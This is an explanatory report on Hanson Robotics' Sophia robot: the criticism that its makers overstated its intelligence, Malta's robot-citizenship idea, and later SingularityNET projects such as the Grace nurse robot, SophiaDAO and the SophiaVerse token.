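Vincent found an example under the tweet, where one user asked whether Sophia or someone at Hanson Robotics wrote the tweets. When another user asked if the question was serious, the first said they had no idea. One example doesn't show how common the confusion was, but the question was reasonable because a human had written, in the robot's voice, that the robot was not pretending.

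The terms "Wizard of Oz" and "puppet" fit Sophia's scripted mode much better than its chatbot mode. In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, a hidden person operates the machine, but the chatbot mode picked its replies without one. Bryson, who did not admire the show, also disliked the word "puppet" because it becomes a worse metaphor as AI improves.

### Malta, November 2018

Malta later took up the question of citizenship for robots. At a blockchain conference in Malta in November 2018, the junior minister Silvio Schembri launched work on a national AI strategy. MaltaToday's *Malta to study whether robots can be granted 'citizenship'* reported that this work included a pilot project with SingularityNET to design a test of whether robots understood a citizen's rights and responsibilities. Goertzel said that if a robot could show such knowledge, there was no reason it shouldn't be a citizen.

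The Inverse journalist Mike Brown reported in *Robot Citizenship* that Goertzel based his rough idea of the test on the American naturalisation exam. The AI would have to understand a country's laws, answer questions about them and apply them to real situations. Goertzel told Gill, of the news site Cheddar, that this was "more than most humans can do, to be honest".

A list of questions would be a poor test for Sophia, since its chatbot was best at giving prepared replies. Applying the law to new cases is a better test, but it still measures only competence, and a program could pass without having any interests for citizenship to protect. The philosopher David Gunkel, who takes questions about the legal standing of robots seriously, told Brown he had yet to see a persuasive argument for making them citizens. He pointed out that corporations already have legal personality without being citizens.

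François Piccione, an adviser to the Maltese government, described a certificate with limited rights and obligations, which would be much closer to company law. According to Bizcommunity, Wayne Grixti, who headed the AI task force, went further and said, while sitting beside Sophia, that Maltese citizenship would also give robots access to the European Union. Critics called the idea "daft", and The Shift News (2018) reports that Schembri then said the project would involve only "citizenship tests". The Next Web compared it to the work of a shifty public-relations agency. None of these accounts describes a finished test.

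Bryson's phrase about buying citizens had an unintended meaning in Malta, which was already selling passports to wealthy foreigners. Bizcommunity also reports that, according to Grixti, the idea behind the Maltese government's plans came from Sophia's Saudi citizenship, a publicity gesture with no known legal content.

Later that month, the roboticist Noel Sharkey discussed this kind of influence in *Mama Mia It's Sophia* (2018), which asked whether the robot's critics were "just jealous buzz-kills" or something deeper was going on. He noted that Sophia was not the first show robot to become a celebrity. But critics were now accusing its makers of misrepresenting AI to policymakers as well as to the public, while decisions about how to use the technology were still open. Malta is the best example of this in Sophia's case, though Schembri's staff presumably knew what the robot was and may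 have wanted the publicity as much as the Saudi government did.

### "Basically alive"

Hanson made the plainest false statement six months before Riyadh, on *The Tonight Show*. He told Jimmy Fallon that Sophia could understand conversation and form relationships. When Fallon asked whether the robot was "basically alive", Hanson replied, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive," according to Quartz. Vincent called the remark "grossly misleading" in his November article, though he placed it on Jimmy Kimmel's show.

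In Hanson's defence, Fallon supplied the words and the programme is a comedy. But the description before them was serious, and "understand conversation" was also untrue of a system that matched keywords. Hanson knew the difference, since he later told TahawulTech that "Sophia is not alive, and there are no machines that are alive yet". The "hurt" tweet was similarly untrue because it attributed a feeling to a robot that had none.

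Most of the show made no false claims, but the scripted jokes and lifelike smile invited the audience to draw a false conclusion. This effect was partly deliberate. Goertzel told Vincent that talk of probabilistic logic meant nothing to people, but that if he showed them a beautiful smiling robot face, "they get the feeling that AGI may indeed be nearby and viable". Hanson told Riccio in 2018 that Sophia should be "simultaneously real and a work of aspirational fiction". An audience can enjoy that mixture, but it needs to know which parts are fiction.

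### How the replies hold up

Goertzel told Ghosh that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. This is largely true. He explained the software's limits to Quartz and The Verge within three weeks of Riyadh, and described the three control modes to Ghosh. His reply clears him of making one false claim, but LeCun was complaining about the whole presentation, and Goertzel was chief scientist of the company responsible for it. When Vincent asked about Hanson's phrase "basically alive", Goertzel said that Hanson "always speaks from his heart" and was an artist who wanted his sculptures to come alive. That may explain the remark but does not make it more accurate.

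Goertzel's second reply was that Facebook's AI was narrow too, so LeCun should not call one kind real and the other fake. He was right that neither company had AGI, and face tracking is AI whoever does it. But Facebook did not tell users that its news-feed software felt hurt. Goertzel also accused Facebook of using machine learning to spread Russian propaganda, which Ghosh thought somewhat exaggerated. Facebook's conduct had no bearing on whether Sophia misled people. On the AI Podcast in 2020, Goertzel said he would have felt "much more humbled" if the criticism had come from Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, but this did not address the criticism itself.

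Goertzel gave Vincent a more interesting argument. For most of his career, he said, people had thought human-level AI was hopeless. He expected it in five to ten years, so "thinking we're already there is a smaller error" than thinking it will never come. His forecast covers November 2022 to November 2027, a period that is almost over. AI has advanced enormously since 2017, and the prediction that human-level AI would never come now looks much worse than Goertzel's.

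Measured in years, Goertzel may well have been right about which error was smaller. But people also rely on what they think machines can do today when they draft laws, buy tokens or decide whether to trust a robot, and for those decisions, believing that AGI has already arrived can be the worse mistake. Goertzel could avoid both errors by saying that AGI might be ten years off and that Sophia was nothing like it. He more or less said this in interviews, but the stage show gave a different impression.

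The frankest defence was publicity. "What does a startup get out of having massive international publicity?" Goertzel asked Vincent. "This is obvious." According to figures Hanson gave Riccio, Sophia earned $30,000 to $50,000 per appearance and $200,000 to $350,000 for a commercial, not counting any help with the token sale. This income and publicity explain the show but don't justify it. Goertzel later said on the podcast that if he hadn't known Hanson, he would probably have been "very annoyed" himself, because people raising money to build AGI would meet funders who thought it already existed.

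Goertzel told Ghosh that people want to relate to Sophia as a character even after they hear that the robot doesn't understand them. He credited Hanson with the same view: "You can tell people exactly how it's working and they won't care." His best evidence was a demonstration in Austin, Texas, where visitors talked to Hanson's Philip K. Dick robot without knowing that a man in the next room was operating it. The team then showed them the operator, but Goertzel said they still believed they had been talking to Dick.

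The story comes from one informal demonstration, and those visitors learned the truth only after forming their impression. If Hanson is right that disclosure spoils nothing, the company had no reason to hold back. Goertzel accepted that the company should be open, and said he had nudged it that way. He then asked whether, if people still believe too much after being told, one should "keep fooling them when they want to be fooled". He thought one should if the purpose was good, as with a robot that comforts a sick patient. His example of a bad purpose was a humanlike door-to-door sales robot that cheats people out of their money. Selling tokens is not in itself cheating, but Sophia's work in the autumn of 2017 was much closer to selling than to comforting patients.

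In November 2018 the World AI Show in Mauritius invited Bryson to speak and then announced Sophia as though the robot were a human participant. *Putting Sophia or Diella on stage, ethically* (Bryson, 2018) reproduces her letters to the organisers. She first refused to take part in "this kind of fraud", then set two conditions: the organisers must say who had written the robot's keynote, and one of its programmers must join the panel to answer questions. She could not make the journey, but she heard afterwards that the organisers had told the audience the speech was completely scripted. They had also introduced Sophia as a citizen of Saudi Arabia.

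## Later joint projects and the effect on SingularityNET's credibility, 2018 to 2026

Goertzel stepped down as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics in spring 2019. On 11 April, Hanson Robotics (2019) announced that Amit Kumar Pandey, from SoftBank Robotics Europe, was joining immediately as chief technology officer and chief science officer, and that Goertzel would become "Chief Science Advisor". The Org's *Ben Goertzel* lists him as chief scientist until March 2019, while Coruzant's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* gives "early 2019" and also lists him as a current adviser to the company. The dates are consistent if he stopped work as chief scientist in March and the company announced his successor a few weeks later. It is unclear when he stopped being an adviser.

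Goertzel said he left because blockchain work took up his time, and nothing suggests that the quarrel with LeCun drove him out. The company was changing its management anyway. Jeanne Lim had become chief executive in January and told Fortune (2019) that there was "a lot of work ahead of us to really scale our business". Goertzel's departure affected Sophia because Pandey was now responsible for developing the AI behind the company's robots. From then on, Goertzel and Hanson worked together mainly through new ventures.

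### Grace, the robot nurse

The first of these projects was Awakening Health, which Hanson Robotics and the SingularityNET spin-off Singularity Studio set up in 2020 to build Grace, a humanoid robot for elderly and isolated people. According to Voicebot's *Awakening Health Launches Humanoid Robot Healthcare Assistant Named Grace*, the body came from Hanson Robotics' Sophia 2020 platform and the conversational AI from SingularityNET. Goertzel led the work on Grace's software as chief AI scientist, according to his biography on the podcast site TWIML, *Ben Goertzel*. In their 2021 essay, Hanson and colleagues wrote that Grace's mind combined OpenCog with neural networks and was "architected for deployment on the SingularityNET platform". This describes Grace's design and does not show that the robot ran on the platform. Buyers of the AGI token had heard a similar claim about Sophia in 2017.

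Reuters reported on Grace in June 2021, in a story carried by Virgin Radio Dubai and NDTV. The robot wore a blue nurse's uniform and had a thermal camera in its chest to take temperatures. David Lake, Awakening Health's chief executive, intended to mass-produce a beta version by August and deploy Grace fully in 2022 in places including Hong Kong, mainland China, Japan and Korea. Each robot cost about as much as a luxury car, but Hanson expected the price to fall once the company was making tens or hundreds of thousands. The venture already had an agreement with Connected Living, an American technology supplier to retirement communities. The Next Web's *Grace the robot nurse can’t replace human caregivers* (2021) called Grace a prototype that would at best add to what human carers did.

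Janet Adams, SingularityNET's chief operating officer, went much further in an article for MVPro Media, calling Grace "in some meaningful ways" the most empathetic humanoid anyone had created. She cited its ability to recognise seven human emotions and mirror people's expressions, though even perfect mirroring would fall some way short of empathy. The Loving AI software also recognised seven emotions but made many mistakes. If Grace inherited this software, which seems likely but is undocumented, the robot would often have mirrored the wrong emotion.

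In September 2021, Input Output Group, which develops the Cardano blockchain, announced that Awakening Health had chosen Cardano for Grace (Hennis, 2021, *Cardano Blockchain To Power a New Humanoid Robot Named Grace*). In its announcement, *Cardano enters the age of AI as it welcomes Grace*, the company said Cardano would allow Grace to meet American and European rules on medical and personal data, and promised better performance and lower, more predictable costs. It is hard to see how Cardano would help Grace meet the European rules, because European law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances and blockchain records are meant to be permanent. Engineers can avoid this conflict by storing patient data off the blockchain, but the announcement does not describe such a design.

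More than a year after the August deadline passed, Goertzel was still introducing Grace at conferences. In October 2022 he was on the programme of AMMG, which organises meetings on age-management medicine (AMMG, 2022). In July 2023 he demonstrated Grace at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva, by asking it how to advise a nurse in a difficult situation. The robot replied that the decision about treatment belonged to the patient. Timoshenko, in *Unleashing the power of connection*, took this as a sign that Grace understood ethical issues, but Goertzel told the audience that Grace "is not a moral agent like a human is".

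The best evidence that Grace was useful comes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Its paper *Assisting Medical Staff using a Humanoid Robot Grace* describes how a research group worked with Haven of Hope Hospital to find out whether the robot could help staff with jobs such as interviewing patients and patrolling wards. This is a sensible use for a prototype. However, none of these accounts mentions a production run, or a hospital or retirement home that bought a Grace. Awakening Health could have sold a few robots quietly, but it sought publicity so eagerly that it would probably have announced mass production.

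### SophiaDAO, or how a robot might own itself

In March 2021 Hanson and Goertzel proposed to hand Sophia's upbringing to a new non-profit organisation, SophiaDAO. They compared Hanson Robotics to the robot's parents and the organisation to a legal guardian. Its members would help to decide how Sophia's character, values and software developed, and how people could use the robot. The plan had three phases:

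| Phase | Who would be in control | How they would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Partial decentralisation | A conventional non-profit foundation, advised by its members | Three "Schools" with a third of the votes each: the Guardians (trusted figures), the Academy (developers and teachers) and the Friends (anyone) |
| 2. Full decentralisation | All human members | Blockchain voting, perhaps weighted by reputation |
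| 3. Robo-autonomy | Sophia | The robot would hold most of the governance tokens, and human votes would be advisory |

The details of the Schools come from Imran (2021), who was helping to design the organisation. The Friends would vote with SOPHIA tokens, and members with more tokens would have more votes. Hanson and colleagues claimed that a DAO "fundamentally solves" the problem of managers who put their own interests first. Under the voting rule Imran described, though, a rich enough buyer could dominate the Friends. The limit of a third of the votes for each School would limit that buyer's power in the first phase, but this protection might disappear in the second.

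The third phase would begin when the members, advised by experts, judged that Sophia had reached human-level intelligence, sentience and consciousness. They would then unlock a reserve of tokens that would give the robot a majority. The founders also intended Sophia to own its intellectual property eventually, though they had not worked out the legal details.

This has two difficulties. The people judging whether Sophia was ready would lose their power if they said yes, so they would have a reason to keep saying no. And a robot's software determines how it votes, so anyone able to alter the software could control the organisation. The essay raises the risk of people with bad aims taking over, but its safeguards (the Schools and the reputation system) belong to the first two phases.

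SophiaDAO would also have accepted responsibility for any harm Sophia caused. Bryson had warned in 2017 that companies might use artificial persons to escape liability. A small foundation that takes responsibility for a company's robot could have much the same effect, unless it had enough money or insurance to pay for the damage.

The plan seems to have stalled early. The founders said the organisation was at an "incipient stage", and Imran thought a full DAO was "still a few years away". SingularityNET was still promoting the plan the following year, when Adams appeared with Sophia at a cryptocurrency conference for a session called *Tokenised AI for Robots, Avatars and Mind-Uploads* (2022). There is no clear sign that SophiaDAO ever held a vote or issued its token, and Sophia has not taken control of it.

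### SophiaVerse and a three-dollar market

The same session promoted SophiaVerse, a plan for an online world in which people and AI systems would form what the organisers called a collective hive mind. SophiaVerse did issue a token, SOPH, which is separate from the proposed SOPHIA voting token. Alchemy's directory entry *SophiaVerse* describes a game, developed jointly by Hanson Robotics and the SingularityNET Foundation, in which players run virtual laboratories and give lessons. Data from the lessons would help train an AI system linked to the real robot.

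Part of this was built. The design agency Verse Digital announced that it had opened a headquarters for SophiaVerse in Decentraland, a virtual world where users can own plots of land. Visitors could play games, talk to a chatbot and earn SOPH Points, which they could exchange for items such as clothes for their avatars. Verse Digital had been paid to help create the headquarters, so its claim that visitors were taking part in an "AI Human Hive Mind" deserves little weight. The agency gives no example of anything Sophia learned from a visitor.

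In May 2024 SOPH traded at about 5 cents, and CoinMarketCap recorded roughly $152,000 of trading in a day. By mid-November 2026 the price was about 0.06 cents. CoinGecko's *SophiaVerse* listed it at 99.8 per cent below its peak and recorded $3 of trading in 24 hours. At that price, all the SOPH in circulation was worth about $159,000, less than the cost of building one Sophia by Riccio's figures. Even that overstates the tokens' value, because nobody could sell more than a tiny fraction of them in a market that small.

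The only use for SOPH stated on the same page is as money in *Sophia Age of Singularities*, a game listed as "upcoming". The description may be out of date. As of late 2026, SophiaVerse therefore consists of a token with almost no buyers, an old virtual building and some directory entries. It is the only one of the three projects known to have sold a cryptocurrency to the public, and its AI work has produced the fewest results.

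### Sophia after OpenCog

Hanson Robotics meanwhile found research partners at Hong Kong universities. Hong Kong Polytechnic University agreed in 2022 to set up a centre with the company to study social robots, according to PolyU. The same year, researchers from HKUST and Hanson Robotics won a best-paper award at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for work on guiding robots by tracking where a person looks. The speaker's 2023 biography at Rhodes House wrongly described the award as coming from NeurIPS itself. That biography is also the last clear sign of SingularityNET's involvement in research with Sophia.

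*Sentience Quest*, a 2025 paper by Hanson and colleagues, gives the fullest recent account of the robot's software and sets out a new design for Sophia and other machines. A fast layer uses a rules engine to handle reflexes and basic emotional reactions. A slow layer uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to interpret what is happening and help choose goals. A component called the Story Weaver combines all this into a running account of the robot's life and writes a diary that the robot can search later to recall past events.

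This design does not use OpenCog. None of the ten authors lists SingularityNET as an employer, and Goertzel appears only in references to older joint work. Hanson and colleagues call their early results "promising" but give no measurements for the new system. They also admit that prototypes are unlikely to have any real subjective awareness, a more candid statement than the earlier claim that Sophia was "basically alive".

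The paper doesn't name the language models, and it describes a research system, so the software Sophia uses at public events may be different. If Sophia now runs on a modern language model, it can answer questions that nobody prepared for, and it would be a much more capable "chatbot with a face" than it was when people described it that way in 2017. But most of its intelligence would then come from the company that trained the model. Hanson Robotics would supply the face, the character and the memory, which are arguably what it was always best at.

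Sophia was still performing in 2026. On 29 April it sang three songs with the Hong Kong Baptist University Symphony Orchestra at a concert for the university's 70th anniversary. Ho (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that the robot had co-written all three. Sophia explained its creative process on stage and mentioned working with a music coach, Jovanka von Wilsdorf, who also co-wrote *Sentience Quest* under a Hanson Robotics affiliation. The robot said of one song, "We wrote this when a close friend of ours was feeling very low."

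This is the same kind of fiction as the tweet about being hurt, though it does less harm at a concert than in an argument about the robot's abilities. The conductor, Johnny Poon, had invited Sophia after seeing a video in which, he said, the robot "could conduct intelligent conversation". *Live Hong Kong Concert Highlights How Creepy Humanoid Robots Really Are* (Baterna, 2026) focused more on the transparent skull. Ten years after its debut, Sophia could still make the news, but as a strange performer and no longer as a glimpse of the future of AI.

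### Did Sophia help or hurt SingularityNET?

Sophia benefited SingularityNET mainly by drawing attention to it. Few blockchain projects of 2017 appeared on stage at Web Summit, and even fewer had a government minister ask them to help design a citizenship test. Goertzel later attended a United Nations summit because of Grace, a robot nurse that the organisers listed under SingularityNET's name. Input Output Group put Grace in its headline, presumably because readers could picture a robot nurse more easily than a marketplace for algorithms. But SingularityNET had its own reasons to want a cheaper blockchain than Ethereum, so it might well have worked with Input Output Group without a robot.

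The clearest case of harm to SingularityNET's credibility is Business Insider's report of LeCun's attack on Sophia. Ghosh called SingularityNET "Sophia's creator" and Hanson its chairman, which gave readers the impression that a famous AI researcher thought SingularityNET's main product was a scam. Sophia was not SingularityNET's product, but the founders had encouraged the mistake by sharing their "Chief Humanoid" between the two organisations, as in the Web Summit caption that Human Rights Watch reproduced. Because SingularityNET used Sophia as its public face, it should have expected criticism of the robot to extend to it.

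It is much harder to establish how far the damage spread. There seems to be no public survey of AI researchers on the question, and no public testimony from developers, investors or customers who avoided SingularityNET because of the robot. There is also no careful published assessment of SingularityNET's research in which the author explains how much Sophia affected their opinion. Many journalists mocked the robot, but most did not go on to assess OpenCog or the marketplace.

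Token prices can't show whether LeCun's criticism damaged SingularityNET's credibility. The AGI token went on sale in late December 2017. Cryptocurrencies in general peaked a few weeks later, and most then fell for the rest of 2018. LeCun's criticism came in January, so the token's price would have fallen afterward even if traders had never heard of it.

The usual remedy is to subtract the movement of the whole market. In one week of November 2026, for example, SOPH fell 19 per cent while the crypto market fell 14.6 per cent, by CoinGecko's figures, a difference of 4.4 points. But with $3 of trading a day, a single small sale could account for that. The method would work better for the AGI token, which was traded more heavily, but news about Sophia often coincided with other news about SingularityNET. A token's price also reflects what traders expect other traders to pay. Bad publicity can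 raise the price by making the token better known, even if it makes AI researchers think less of the project.

Sophia probably helped SingularityNET with the general public and the cryptocurrency business, and hurt it among AI researchers. The benefit is fairly well supported, but the evidence for the harm comes from the reactions of a few prominent critics and Goertzel's admission that the show would probably have annoyed him too if he hadn't known Hanson. This may have been a worthwhile tradeoff in 2017 for a project selling tokens. It looks worse for a project that needs skilled developers to list their programs on its marketplace and scientists to take its route to AGI seriously.

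By 2026, SingularityNET and its partners had announced a mass-produced robot nurse, a robot that would govern itself and a virtual world where players would train Sophia's mind. There is no good evidence that any of them was delivered. This record is a reason to doubt SingularityNET's future promises, regardless of LeCun's criticism or whether Sophia deceived people.

Goertzel now talks mostly about subjects other than robots. The introduction to DL News' promotional interview *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI* lists Sophia and Grace among his credentials. It credits Grace to his time as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, though he had left that post before Awakening Health existed. In his answers, he discusses Hyperon (the successor to OpenCog) and a new blockchain for AI programs, but doesn't mention Sophia. He mentions humanoid robots once, in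 a list of things outside developers might build with his software, and gives the example of a robot that can find its way around a hospital.
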